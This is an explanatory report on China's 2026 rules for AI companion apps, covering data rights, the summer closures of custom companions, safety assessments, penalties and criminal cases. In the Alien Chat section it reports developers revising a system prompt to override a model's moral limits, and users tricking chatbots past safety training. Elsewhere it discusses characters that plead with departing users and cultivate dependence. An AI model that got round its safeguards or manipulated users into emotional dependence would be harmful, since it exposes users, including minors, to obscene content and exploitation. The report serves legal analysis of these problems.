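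According to 段, 王 and colleagues, the draft requires a person's separate consent before anyone uses their sensitive personal information to build a virtual human. If the person withdraws consent, the virtual human must be deregistered. The son working abroad could therefore end his mother's evening conversations by withdrawing his consent. The draft also requires a conspicuous label containing the words "digital human" at all times, and regulates the use of a dead person's likeness and other personal attributes.

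Consent works badly for the dead because they can't give or withdraw it. A widow may want to hear her husband's voice again while their son finds the idea unbearable. China's Civil Code allows a dead person's spouse, children and parents to sue over misuse of the person's likeness, but it has no rule for whose wishes prevail when they disagree about what counts as misuse. The simplest solution would be for people to record their wishes while alive, as they do for organ donation.

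The rules on virtual humans are still a draft. Chen called for their adoption on 5 August, and by early December 2026 there was no sign that the CAC had issued a final version. Living people already have some protection. In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that using AI to recreate someone's identifiable voice without consent can infringe their rights. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines that extend to any recognisable digital replica, including a cloned face, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). A man can therefore go to court if his former wife makes an AI companion that copies him and shares it online. If she had copied her late father instead, her brother would have to argue that the replica misused their father's likeness, and she could reply that she was his child too.

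## Conversation records and the withdrawal of companions

A user who talks to an AI companion for two years leaves a record that may cover her marriage, health and debts. The provider stores this record and uses it to give the character a memory of her. Article 16 of the Measures gives users some control over the record but none over the character. This began to matter in the summer of 2026, when three of China's biggest general assistants withdrew their custom companions.

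### Copying and deleting

In シティユーワ法律事務所's Japanese translation, Article 16 requires providers to let users copy and delete their chat histories and other past interaction data. The draft, as reproduced by Huanqiu, required providers to allow deletion but not copying. It also let guardians have a child's records deleted and required a guardian's separate consent before a provider shared data collected in minor mode. Article 16 of the final text omits both guardian provisions but keeps the general ban on giving interaction data to third parties without consent.

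The article does not specify a format for copies. If a user and a character exchanged 200 messages a day for two years, the provider could give her one file with all 146,000 messages and their dates, or make her copy them one screen at a time. Either would arguably count as an option to copy. It is also unclear whether "interaction data" includes the persona she wrote or the summaries the app stored as the character's memory, which she would need to rebuild the character elsewhere.

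Deleting a conversation from a provider's servers doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, so users who object to training have to be able to refuse before their conversations are used.

### Training on conversations

The draft barred providers from training models on any interaction data without the user's separate consent. In Chinese privacy law, separate consent means agreement to one specific use, which a company can't obtain through its general terms. CADE's *China moves to tighten rules on using chat logs to train AI* describes the proposal as a significant limit on the use of chat logs. The final text requires separate consent only for interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information.

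Developers had good reason to object to the draft. Real conversations provide data they can't easily buy, such as which replies users regenerate and which ones end the chat. If only a fifth of users agreed to training on their conversations, a company would lose most of this data, and the rest would probably be unrepresentative because people with the most private conversations are the most likely to refuse. The draft's definition also covered nearly every chatbot, so the rule would have applied to assistants that people use for homework and spreadsheets.

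The narrower rule depends on what counts as sensitive. China's Personal Information Protection Law defines sensitive information as information whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. This includes medical and financial details, religious beliefs, a person's movements, and any personal information about a child under 14. A provider therefore needs separate consent for a message such as "I've stopped taking my antidepressants", but probably not for "My sister hasn't rung me since the funeral", even though the user may find that harder to say. Ordinary personal information still needs a legal basis, but agreement to a privacy policy may be enough.

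A provider that wants to train on the rest has to filter out the sensitive messages with software that processes both kinds. If the software misses 5% of a million sensitive messages, 50,000 end up in the training data. Sorting message by message also fails when remarks that are harmless alone are sensitive together. A user may mention her street one week, her shifts the next and her absent husband a month later, and from these a stranger can work out when she is at home alone.

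The rule also makes it harder to train models to respond well to suicidal users. The most useful conversations for this contain health information, so a provider can't train on them without separate consent. Asking for consent during a crisis would be inappropriate. A provider could ask at registration, or invite users to donate old conversations later, but it would get fewer conversations.

Article 16 restricts only training models on chat logs and sharing the logs with third parties. It doesn't stop a company from studying its logs to find the moment when users are most willing to pay for a character's secret, though general privacy law may restrict this.

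### Questions a companion shouldn't ask

Article 8(3) bans content that draws out or fraudulently obtains state secrets, confidential official information, trade secrets, private matters or personal information. The draft mentioned only classified and sensitive information, so the final text extends the protection to users' ordinary private lives.

Read literally, the ban on drawing out private information would make companionship impossible, because it would cover questions a friend would ask, such as "How did the scan go?" Under a workable reading, a violation would depend on the pressure on the user and the purpose of the question. Suppose an engineer tells his companion that work was exhausting and then volunteers a detail about an unreleased chip. The companion hasn't drawn the secret out of him. It would be doing so if it kept asking which factory will make the chip and said that people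 who trust each other don't hide things. Either way, the detail ends up in the provider's records, where its protection depends on Article 16.

### What closed and what stayed open

Article 20 requires a provider to tell users in advance before it stops offering an anthropomorphic interaction service or, if it can't, to publish an announcement promptly. The article sets no minimum notice period, so a message the night before would satisfy the wording. The draft expressly covered the withdrawal of a function and faults that made the service unusable. The final text covers only stopping the service, so a company might argue that removing companions from an app that stays open doesn't count, but the better reading is that the companion feature is itself the service.

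Tencent removed custom companions from Yuanbao on 30 June 2026. On 3 July, ByteDance announced that Doubao's custom companions would close on 15 July, according to IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026). Qwen gave notice of the same change a day later. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* puts monthly users in March at about 345 million for Doubao and 166 million for Qwen, though most of these users had probably never made a companion.

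The table relies mainly on a comparison of company notices and press reports by Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*.

| App | What happened | Notice | Access to old conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Custom companions closed on 30 June | Date unclear | Ended at closure; the notice advised users to copy or screenshot them first |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Custom companions closed on 15 July | 3 July (12 days) | The notice allowed viewing and saving until 15 October |
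| Qwen (Alibaba) | Human-like and user-made characters due to close on 10 July, the wider feature on 15 July | 4 July (6 and 11 days) | Ended at closure; the notice advised users to copy, screenshot or export them first |
| Maoxiang (ByteDance) | Stayed open, with two-hour reminders and blocked characters in minor mode | No closure | App still open; no promise to import Doubao characters |
| Xingye (MiniMax) | Stayed open, with fewer characters and a night lockout for minors | No closure | App still open |
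| Zhumengdao | Stayed open, with a review of existing content, clearer AI labels and stronger protection for minors | Changes announced by 13 July | App still open |

It is unclear why Qwen has two closure dates. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, describes a closure in two steps, while Yuan and colleagues do not rule out that Alibaba revised its schedule. On the afternoon of 15 July, Beijing News reporters could still open the companion pages in both Doubao and Qwen and use the recommended characters. Doubao's page was gone by the evening.

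The companies had known the final rules since 10 April, 96 days before they took effect, but ByteDance gave Doubao's users only 12 days' notice. Qwen's users were worse off, because they lost their histories on the day that Article 16's right to copy them came into force. They could still request a copy under the Personal Information Protection Law, which gives people a general right to their own data, though making a formal request is much harder than pressing a button.

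### Why the companies closed them

The Measures didn't order any of this. They allow adults to have virtual partners, and Article 3 calls for "tolerant and prudent" supervision that varies with the type and level of service. Doubao's notice gave a "product function adjustment" as the reason and didn't mention the rules. But it is hard to believe that three competitors removed the same feature by coincidence in the fortnight or so before the rules took effect. *豆包、千问双双砍掉智能体功能，7月15日同步下线* (杨, 2026) reports that regulators had already told the big platforms in a briefing to verify minors and to prevent emotional inducement and overspending. A company might well have taken such a briefing as pressure, though 杨 mentions no instruction to close anything.

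Zhang Linghan told Southern Metropolis Daily that the platforms' main worry was that a character built as a tool might acquire emotional memory and gradually become a companion, which would bring it under the Measures' definition. There were too many characters to check one by one, so the companies closed access to them to be safe. Tian Feng, who heads an AI research institute, thought user-made characters exposed the platforms to unlimited liability for reviewing them. He pointed out that a campaign by Shanghai's internet regulator had removed 14,000 characters that broke the rules. He argued that for a big platform earning money from productivity tools, moving user-made characters out of the main app was the cheapest way to comply.

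Providers have to keep watching conversations because a character's persona doesn't show how its relationship with a user will develop. A character described as a study partner may be acting as a girlfriend by the hundredth message. Checking each character once would not have been so expensive. If an app hosted five million characters and a reviewer spent three minutes on each, the work would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 people for a year. ByteDance could afford that, and software could do much of the work.

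Even this can't have been impossible, because ByteDance still lets people create characters on its companion app Maoxiang, and Doubao's notice directed users there. Zhu Keli, founding director of an economic research institute, gave Beijing News a more convincing explanation, which he called risk isolation. Companies can put emotional characters in a separate app with its own review system and protections for minors. A regulator suspending Maoxiang would hurt ByteDance less than an app store removing Doubao over a few badly behaved characters, because Doubao is its main route to hundreds of millions of people. The threat of losing Doubao is also far more serious than the small fines in the Measures.

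Commercial motives also played a part. People in the industry told China Newsweek (*“擦边”，一夜终结*, 2026) that custom companions had relatively few users and weren't central to the big companies' AI plans, and so didn't justify the extra compliance costs. Li Di, who runs the AI company Nextie, said that computing costs for most emotional companion products were ten times the revenue they could expect. Some users suspected that ByteDance was closing a free feature to push them towards a product that made more money. That suspicion fits the referral to Maoxiang, but it doesn't explain why Tencent and Alibaba closed the same feature.

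The most likely explanation combines these motives. The closure came when it did because the Measures made the feature risky, and the feature added too little to a general assistant to be worth repairing. Xingye and Zhumengdao faced the same rules but had no other business inside their apps to protect, so they had a strong reason to make changes and stay open.

### Moving a companion

Yuan and colleagues studied how users reacted on RedNote (Xiaohongshu), a Chinese social network for sharing pictures with text. They searched for public posts from 10 April to 10 August 2026, using 55 combinations of terms, and retrieved 4,035 posts with images. A language model running on their own computers selected 1,556 that seemed relevant. In a test sample of 200 posts, its labels matched two researchers' final judgement 94.5% of the time.

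The researchers then drew 120 posts at random, making sure to include posts from before, during and after the closures, with different lengths and numbers of comments. By the time they collected the discussions, 31 of these posts were no longer accessible. They read the remaining 89, along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, and grouped what people said into themes. To protect users' privacy, they paraphrased every remark they reported.

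Some users kept their old accounts, hoping the companion would return. Others copied its persona, conversations, pictures and voice to another service, which they called a "shelter" or a "new home". They rewrote instructions, asked the character to summarise its personality, and tested what it remembered after the move. More technical users rebuilt companions with rented models or models they ran on their own machines. People who knew how to do this shared tools and guides, and some sorted strangers' chat histories for them.

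A second app might also close or change its model, and a company that rents out a model can withdraw it. Running the model at home avoids both problems but requires equipment and skill. When one commenter suggested this, another replied that they didn't own a computer. The sensible advice that followed was to save the records now and rebuild the companion later.

Even a good copy often failed to bring back the same companion. The model receives only a few stored memories at a time, so a character with a complete archive can still fail to mention a relevant one. One user's companion no longer seemed to know their shared past and referred to events that had never happened. The new model may also express the same persona differently. One user complained that the character kept its name and endearments but sounded cold. If the new app doesn't let characters write first, a companion that used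 to say good morning has to wait for the user to write.

Some moves succeeded. One user said the conversation still flowed naturally and the old details were there, and another felt that the companion had returned once the character, model and memories were back in place. Others found the voice familiar but the companion's reasoning only partly so. For one person, the change in manner after the move felt like losing a lover for a second time. No fixed set of elements determined whether a move succeeded, and a user who had rebuilt everything might still feel that she was talking to a stranger.

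A right to copy is therefore useful, but it can't guarantee what users most want. Better exports would help with memory if they included the persona and the stored summaries in a form other apps could read, but they wouldn't supply the old model. A company could keep that model available for a while, but it would have to keep running the service it had decided to close.

### What users wanted instead

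Many users accepted that companions needed rules, but objected to what they called a one-size-fits-all response. They said it treated adults like children and a relationship of several years like a passing experiment. They proposed longer notice, complete exports, read-only access to old conversations and help with moving. They also wanted adults to be able to choose their companions' roles, and people to be able to appeal if a company restricted their accounts. One user said they would have accepted identity checks or reasonable charges if existing relationships could continue.

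The Measures already meet some of these wishes. They require stronger protection for minors and time reminders, and they allow adults to choose roles, all of which users supported. Users objected mainly to the companies' decision to close the feature instead of building those safeguards. But the Measures don't specify the length of notice or the contents of an export, and they don't require read-only access or help with moving.

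Users also disagreed about whom to blame and how to protest. In one discussion, a Doubao user argued that if the rules required the closure, Maoxiang should have closed too. Another replied that Maoxiang had better safeguards and was built for role-play, but others disputed whether those differences mattered. Some wanted to pressure ByteDance by leaving bad reviews for Maoxiang. Maoxiang's users objected that they had attachments of their own and had done nothing to Doubao's users.

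These discussions can't show how many people felt this way. RedNote's users tend to be young and urban, people who post about a loss may be more distressed than those who stay silent, and some commenters may never have had a companion. The search terms included "AI lover" and "opposition to AI-agent removal", which would turn up grieving users more easily than the relieved parents Just Security also mentions. Posts from after the closures were the most likely to be missing, with 14 of the 34 selected no longer accessible, so the study has less evidence of how people adapted. It also ended two months before Doubao's cutoff for saving records. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and add that users' theories about the companies are not evidence of the companies' motives.

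### A rule against emotional harm

China Newsweek interviewed a woman it calls Yang Shuming, whose boyfriend died in a car accident at the end of June. She gave a custom companion his voice, his history and their memories together, hoping it would help her through the grief. Four days after she finished, she learned that it would shut down, which she said felt like losing him again.

Such cases strongly suggest that rules meant to prevent emotional harm also contributed to it. The companies chose to close the services, but they did so because of the rules and the deadline the rules set. Regulators could also have foreseen the distress. Yuan and colleagues cite the American companion app Replika, which removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority took action. Researchers later documented users who mourned their companions as if the companions had become someone else.

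The CAC justifies the Measures by the harms of leaving companions unregulated. Before the closures, an official explaining the rules cited ethical problems and dangers to minors' health, information security and people's lives. Zhang Linghan told China Newsweek that one-sided, risk-free affection easily makes people dependent and weakens their ability to handle conflict and form deep relationships. According to Xin Yanyan, the Chinese approach treats these users as vulnerable, so their wish to continue can't settle the matter. Li Di defended an initial overcorrection, arguing that after years of uncontrolled growth, strict limits that are later relaxed would help the industry agree on what it should do.

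Someone distressed by an app's closure was relying on it heavily, and might have been hurt more by a later closure, after more years of attachment. But grief shows only that the attachment was strong, while Article 8(5) is concerned with damage caused by the companion. Another of the magazine's interviewees, Cheng Lu, had confided in a character for about 18 months after troubles with her family, studies and friends. She said that feeling accepted by it had made her less sensitive about her real relationships. She may be wrong about herself, but the closure removed her companion without anyone checking whether it was harming her.

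The closures may not have reduced dependence. Users who followed Doubao's advice moved from a general assistant to an app built around characters. Just Security notes that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on 15 July, said only that the app "may" require age verification. The article also warns that users could move to smaller apps that are slower to comply. Those users would continue the habit with less protection.

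The more precise regulation that Dong and Wang propose might have given companies a clearer reason to keep low-risk companions. A smaller change would have prevented much of the distress without requiring any new judgement about users. Some companions will always shut down because companies fail or lose interest, and others can change while they are still running. Wu Han, another interviewee, noticed in April that the "gentle older sister" she had created had turned cold and was refusing hugs because Wu was too young. She guessed that the company had started adjusting the character. Article 20 doesn't require companies to give notice of such changes.

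Li Di's argument for overcorrecting at first works only if people can recover what they lost when the limits are later relaxed. A minimum notice period would give them time to save their records, and a period of read-only access after closure would help those who missed the announcement. Neither measure would let a harmful character continue talking to users. ByteDance offered three months of access to Doubao's old conversations although no rule set the length, so Article 20 could reasonably require the same of every provider still in business.

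## Enforcement

By early December 2026, no Chinese regulator appeared to have announced a penalty under the Measures. Authorities had removed companion apps, summoned one company and jailed the developers of other apps, but the known cases began before the Measures took effect and mostly concerned sexual content. The Measures rely mainly on paperwork and orders to correct problems, and their largest fine is less than Xingye and its overseas version earned in half a day in 2025.

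### Preparing to launch

Before launching a companion app for adults, a company needs the internal systems listed in Article 9. In シティユーワ法律事務所's Japanese translation, these cover algorithm audits, ethics review, content management, network and data security, risk planning and emergency response. The company must also have content-moderation technology and staff suited to the type of service, its size and its users. The Measures set no ratio of moderators to users, so the company has to decide how many it needs.

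According to Zhitong Finance, the draft's list also included systems for protecting personal information and preventing telecom fraud. Privacy law already requires systems for protecting personal information. The removal of the fraud requirement is harder to explain, because Article 13 still requires providers to respond when a user faces a major financial loss, and fraud is a common cause.

Article 10(1) makes providers responsible for a service from deployment to closure. Safety measures must launch together with the functions they cover. If Lamplight adds voice calls in May, it can't wait until July to make its crisis detection work on speech. Providers must also monitor the service, correct systematic errors, deal with safety incidents and keep logs. If a new model made every Lamplight character slightly more possessive, that would be a systematic error, and the company would notice it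 only by comparing conversations from before and after the change.

The AI ethics review measures of spring 2026 add detail to one item on Article 9's list. According to Latham & Watkins, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up an ethics committee and review that work. Certain high-risk activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need expert review. 段, 王 and colleagues describe the measures as turning abstract principles into a procedural threshold that others can check. An AI companion is designed to affect emotions, so Lamplight should at least ask whether it needs expert review.

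An ethics committee could ask useful questions, such as why the company kept the persona that users found hardest to leave, but the company appoints the committee and has a stake in its answers. The robot maker UBTech told Southern Metropolis Daily that its committee covers everything from research to sales of its humanoid companion robots, which cost 119,800 to 990,000 yuan (about $18,000 to $149,000). UBTech also said that its robots offer company and are not a "boyfriend, girlfriend or partner", which is a stricter position than that of the Measures, which allow adults to have virtual partners. Evidence that the committee has stopped or changed a product would show its value better than the number of departments it covers.

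### Filing, assessment and licensing

Lamplight has to register its algorithm and assess its own safety, but it doesn't need a licence under the Measures.

| Procedure | What the company submits | What officials do | Does it need approval first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | A description of the algorithm and a self-assessment | Register it and check the filing every year | No |
| Safety assessment | Its own report on risks and safeguards | Review the report and, if necessary, order a new one or inspect | The Measures don't require it |
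| Licence, as for video games | An application | Grant or refuse permission | Yes |

Article 26 requires providers to file their algorithms under the 2022 recommendation provisions, and to update or cancel the filing when necessary. Those provisions give a company ten working days after launch to file, so filing is closer to registration than to prior approval. They apply only to services that meet the public opinion test, and Article 26 doesn't make clear whether a companion app that fails that test must also file. Latham & Watkins assumes the 2022 provisions still determine who has to file. A cautious company would file anyway, since app stores check for a filing.

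Filing is harder to distinguish from licensing for the underlying model. Public chatbots that meet the public opinion test also go through a filing under the generative AI measures, and officials can test the model before they accept the filing. Many companies treat acceptance as permission to launch. Lamplight could avoid some of the work by renting a model that has already been through the filing.

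The analyst Tian Feng told Southern Metropolis Daily that emotional companionship for older people and others with special needs would become a business that requires a qualification. The Measures do not create such a requirement, although Article 31 applies the rules of the health care and financial industries to companions that offer those services.

### What triggers a safety assessment

Under Article 22, a provider must assess its service and send the report to the provincial CAC office in any of these cases:

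- It launches an anthropomorphic interaction service or adds such features to an existing one.
- New technology changes the service significantly.
- The service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- The service may pose a risk to national security or the public interest.
- The CAC and other departments specify another case.

A CAC office at the provincial level or above can also order an assessment. The draft already included the user thresholds, according to a translated extract on Webull, an investment platform.

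Lamplight needs an assessment even if it launches with no users. Latham & Watkins says the assessment is due before launch, while the Japanese translation refers only to the time of launch. If the app reaches 100,000 monthly users with 400,000 accounts, it needs another assessment, because meeting either the monthly-user threshold or the account threshold is enough. The Measures don't set a date for the one after that, so an app that grew from 100,000 monthly users to five million without changing its technology might have no clear duty to do another until an official asked.

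Article 23 requires the provider's report to concentrate on safety measures, training data, the handling of users in crisis, the protection of minors and older people, complaints, and the correction of earlier problems. The report must also describe the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. Dependence and manipulation don't appear by name. A provider can describe its dependence warnings under safety measures, but the article doesn't require it to disclose what its training rewards or how its characters respond when a user says goodbye.

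Averages can also hide the users who matter most. If Lamplight reports that people spend an average of 40 minutes a day on the app, 95% of them may spend 23 minutes while the other 5% spend six hours. A provincial official would need the whole distribution to see this, but Article 23 doesn't expressly require it.

Every year the provincial office reviews the reports on paper and checks the facts. If a provider hasn't carried out the assessment as required, the office must order it to redo the assessment by a deadline, and may inspect its premises if necessary. Unlike TC260's test for generative AI, the assessment has no question bank or pass mark. Lamplight's report could be complete and still contain little information about what the characters say to users.

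The work may still have discouraged large companies. In *拿什么养活AI 伴侣？* (2026), on the business site Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan argues that a big platform had to go through the full assessment even if it kept only its task-oriented custom companions. Strictly, Article 22 doesn't apply to features without sustained emotional interaction. But the platform would have had to rule out the gradual drift into companionship that Zhang Linghan described, and Wang thinks three months was too short for that.

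### Complaints, app stores and the sandbox

Once Lamplight is running, most warnings about it will probably come from its users. Article 21 requires an easy way to complain, a published procedure and a time limit for replies. On the day the Measures took effect, Beijing Daily reporters rang the number listed on Xingye's website for reporting harmful content and heard a recording that the line was out of service.

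A broken hotline also distorts the safety assessment, which must cover how the provider handles complaints. A provider may receive few complaints because users are happy or because they have no way to complain. Officials could compare the provider's count with complaints made elsewhere. On 15 July, Beijing News found 344 complaints about custom companions on a consumer complaints site. One customer had bought an "AI girlfriend" membership that promised unlimited chat, then learned that unlimited chat required a more expensive membership.

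Article 25 requires app stores to verify that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing. If an app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, attach a warning, suspend it or remove it. The verification covers only documents, so stores have no duty to test how the app's characters behave. The penalties in Article 30 apply only to providers, so regulators would need another law to punish a store that failed to verify an app.

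If Lamplight itself discovers a major safety risk, Article 24 requires it to keep records and to restrict functions, stop serving users or take similar steps. If it found, for example, that a new model encourages self-harm in long conversations, switching back to the old model would be a better first step than closing the app, since an abrupt closure would also affect users in crisis.

Article 28 encourages providers to test new technology and security on an AI sandbox platform, a controlled testing environment that the CAC and other departments are to help build. Lamplight could use it to test its character on simulated users over months of conversation before any real person met the character. But participation is voluntary, and the Measures don't protect participants from penalties. The EU's AI Act shields companies from administrative fines if they follow the sandbox's plan and the authority's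 guidance in good faith. Without such protection, a Chinese company may prefer to look for its worst problems in private.

### From a summons to a fine

Suppose inspectors find that Lamplight's characters plead with users who try to leave, in breach of Article 19. If they consider this a fairly serious safety risk, they can summon the company's legal representative or the person in charge under Article 29. The company must then correct the problem. A summons carries no fine, but a named individual must appear before the regulator, and the summons usually becomes public.

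Shanghai's internet regulator summoned Zhumengdao in June 2025, more than a year before the Measures took effect. According to China Newsweek, the app had generated vulgar, sexually suggestive content that harmed minors' physical and mental health. Reporters found similar problems in Zhumengdao and other apps the following spring, so the summons doesn't seem to have had a lasting effect.

Article 30 sets out what happens if Lamplight breaks the Measures and no higher law provides a penalty:

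1. Regulators issue a warning or public criticism and order the company to correct the breach by a deadline. They may also make it suspend new registrations or other services.
2. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service. They may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.
3. If the breach endangers people's life or health and harm results, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $15,000 to $30,000).

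In the Japanese translation, the lower fine is optional but the order to stop is compulsory. For Lamplight, losing the service would cost far more than either fine. Under this structure, a first offender also has a strong chance of avoiding a fine if the case isn't serious and the company complies. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, names the CAC as the body overseeing compliance, though the industry ministry and the police can also impose these penalties.

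### When a higher law applies

Much of what a companion app can do wrong is already punishable under a law with far higher limits than Article 30.

| Conduct | Law | Highest fine on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misuse of personal information | Personal Information Protection Law | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
| Failing to stop banned content, with especially serious consequences | Amended Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan |
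| Offering minors products that induce addiction | Law on the Protection of Minors | Up to ten times the illegal income if it is at least 1 million yuan |
| Inducing dependence in an adult | The Measures | 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if life or health is harmed |

Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, a network operator that fails to remove banned information faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan, compared with 500,000 yuan before. In serious cases, regulators can also close its website or app. These penalties matter more to companion providers than the law's first article on AI, which promises state support for research, better ethics rules and stronger monitoring of risks but sets no requirements for providers.

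This penalty applies to failures to manage information that users publish, so it suits an obscene character that a user shares publicly better than a private reply written by the model. It is even less suited to users' dependence on a character, because "I missed you today" is not banned information, even if the character writes it 50 times a week to keep a user from going out.

The Measures were written to address emotional dependence, which older laws didn't cover. Oddly, that gap means companies that make adults dependent face only the smallest fines. A company that leaked its users' conversations could be fined 5% of its turnover, while one that deliberately made adult users dependent would risk a fine of 100,000 yuan, unless someone's life or health suffered. Minors are better protected because the law already prohibits products that make them addicted.

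### Fines, revenue and removal from app stores

Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, earned $18.75 million in the first nine months of 2025, or about $69,000 a day. At that rate, the top fine of 200,000 yuan equals about ten and a half hours of revenue. Talkie's earnings come from outside China, and the prospectus figures reported in Beijing Daily cover both apps together. But even if Xingye earned only a tenth of the total, it would earn the amount of the fine in less than five days.

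The top fine would be a slightly greater burden for smaller apps. Wang Zhiyuan puts Maoxiang's revenue at about $2.27 million for the year to May 2026, so the fine would equal nearly five days of its income. A start-up with no revenue might struggle to pay, though it would probably have closed a profitable feature first. By contrast, a 10 million yuan fine under the Cybersecurity Law would equal about three weeks of Xingye and Talkie's combined income.

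Removal from app stores is a more serious threat than a fine. Suppose Lamplight earns $200,000 a month and loses 10% of its paying users every month, but normally replaces them. If the stores remove it for six months, existing users can still use it, but no new users replace those who leave. Its income over the six months falls by about $357,000, roughly 12 times the top fine. An order to stop the service for the same period would cost it all $1.2 million of its income.

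Regulators can get an app removed quickly, as they did with EchoMe. The internet regulator in Hangzhou's Yuhang district told Southern Metropolis Daily on 28 May that it had pressed the company to take the app down and correct its problems. Nearly eight weeks later, the app was still missing from the stores, and no fine had been reported. Pressing a company to remove an app is easier and faster than imposing a formal fine, which requires regulators to notify the company and hear its defence. But it also gives a wrongly accused company less chance to object.

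Removal from app stores does less harm to established apps. Xingye's monthly downloads on Apple devices had fallen from 4.86 million to 930,000 by the time Wang wrote, and he thinks the app now depends on its existing users. Those users could keep talking to their characters after a removal, at least until the app needed an update. Removal also does not necessarily push a company out of the business. MiniMax's first companion app, Glow, left the stores in April 2023 after complaints about pornographic content, and MiniMax now runs Xingye.

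The sanction that matters most is removal for a new app and an order to stop the service for an established one. For a general assistant, the possibility of removal may be enough to make the provider comply.

### Campaigns against bad characters

Chinese regulators often enforce internet rules through campaigns, in which offices across the country look for the same problems over a few months. The Shanghai campaign that Tian Feng mentioned, which removed 14,000 custom companions, was one of these. The scale of the removals is hard to judge without knowing how many characters the city's platforms hosted. If they hosted five million, the campaign removed less than 0.3% of them. The figure also doesn't show how many of the removed characters were obscene and how many caused some other harm.

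On 20 July 2026, five days after the Measures took effect, the CAC announced a four-month national campaign to protect minors online. According to the announcement carried by Xinhua, the first phase covered the summer holidays. Its targets included horror versions of children's cartoons, dangerous challenges, people who trick children into sending intimate photographs, and AI software that creates unsuitable characters and produces suggestive or vulgar content.

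The second phase dealt with issues closer to those in the Measures. Officials were to check how users enter and leave minor modes, and whether those modes contain addictive features such as tipping and paid voting. Recommendation systems were not to use models that lead children to addiction or overspending. Officials were also to look for harmful content in the chat functions of children's smartwatches, which parents may consider safer than phones.

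The four-month campaign ended in November. By early December, the CAC did not appear to have published results for AI companions, such as the number of characters removed or apps suspended. Its separate campaign against the misuse of AI applications entered its second phase on 2 September, according to the news site Southcn. A useful report on either campaign would include how many apps inspectors tested and how many failed, because a count of deleted characters can rise when inspectors work harder or when companies allow more bad characters.

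### The Alien Chat case

Criminal courts imposed the most severe punishment on a companion app's makers in the case of Alien Chat, which offered young people intimate company and emotional support. Its developers launched it in June 2023 and connected it to a language model from outside China. By the time of the investigation, it had more than 116,000 registered users, of whom over 24,000 had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about $545,000) in membership fees, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026).

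Police arrested two people behind the app in April 2024 after a user reported it. An official appraisal examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly selected paying users and classed 3,618 of the chats (29%) as obscene. These involved 141 of the 150 users. The sample shows that sexual conversation was common among paying users, but it doesn't cover the other 92,000 or so users, who had less reason to stay if they wanted something the free version lacked.

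In September 2025, a court in Shanghai's Xuhui district convicted both defendants of making obscene material for profit. One received four years in prison and the other 18 months. They appealed, and on 3 December 2026 the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court changed the offence to making *and disseminating* obscene material for profit. The sentences stayed the same, as Beijing News reported that day in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判*.

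The first court based its reasoning on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. The defendants' prompt permitted extreme violence and explicit sex, including nudity and fetishes. The court took this as evidence that the defendants wanted obscene conversations. It also found that by writing and revising the prompt, they had overcome the model's moral limits and enabled the app to produce such content continuously. They had promoted the app with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for the people who created them.

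Alien Chat's developers put effort into removing the model's restrictions, then sold access to the result and rewarded the creators who attracted users. Together, these actions are much better evidence of intent than the prompt alone, which could mean that the developers permitted sexual content without encouraging it. A writing tool might allow sex scenes because novels contain them, and each conversation in Alien Chat also depended on what the user typed.

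A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, answered the argument about users more directly in a similar case. Legal Daily, in *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), reports that six people built a sexual chatbot whose users picked a character, chatted with it and then paid for images it generated. The service produced more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones but took in only $24,000. The six received sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

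The Yuyao court held that users made their choices within a technical framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had real control over what the model produced. It therefore considered the defendants the makers of the images, even though users had requested them. The judge, Zhu Zhanglin, said that "technical neutrality" did not excuse crime.

Control can't be the only test, because every provider builds the framework in which its users talk. If a user spends an hour tricking Lamplight's character into an explicit scene, the company controls the app but hasn't sought the result. By contrast, the defendants in both cases had deliberately disabled the safeguards. Li Di of Nextie makes the same distinction in China Newsweek, between a company that tries to stop users from steering its model into sex and one that designs its product to steer users there. An engineer at a large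 internet company told the magazine that users can sometimes get past a model's safety training and system prompt, although developers can add a third layer that identifies users' intent and monitors words in real time. If every failure of these safeguards were a crime, almost any chatbot would be too risky to offer.

The dispute over "making" and "disseminating" began long before the appeal. Police detained one defendant for making obscene material. Prosecutors approved his arrest for both making and disseminating it, then indicted him only for disseminating it, but the first court convicted him of making it. The charge was hard to settle because older cases usually involved a film or book that one person produced and others passed around, whereas an AI companion writes new text for a single reader.

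Adding dissemination to the verdict suggests that delivering the text to that reader can count as spreading it, although reports on the day of the judgment did not give the appeal court's reasons. The distinction could affect future sentences. Zhu thinks courts should separate public distribution from closed conversation, and generation on request from generation in bulk. She also wants them to give less weight to very high counts, since software can easily produce thousands of images. This is sensible, because 1,000 pictures that one customer generated and deleted do less harm than one picture sent to 1,000 children.

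### Sex and dependence

The known actions against companion apps have a clear pattern.

| Date | Target | Action | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Glow | Removal from app stores | Pornographic content |
| April 2024 to December 2026 | Alien Chat | Arrests, then prison | Obscene chats |
| June 2025 | Zhumengdao | Summons | Suggestive content and harm to minors |
| September 2025 to October 2026 | Sexual chatbot in the Yuyao case | Arrests, then prison | Obscene images |
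| May 2026 | EchoMe | Removal from app stores | Sexual content and weak protection of minors |
| July to November 2026 | Many platforms | National campaign | Suggestive characters, then addictive features for minors |

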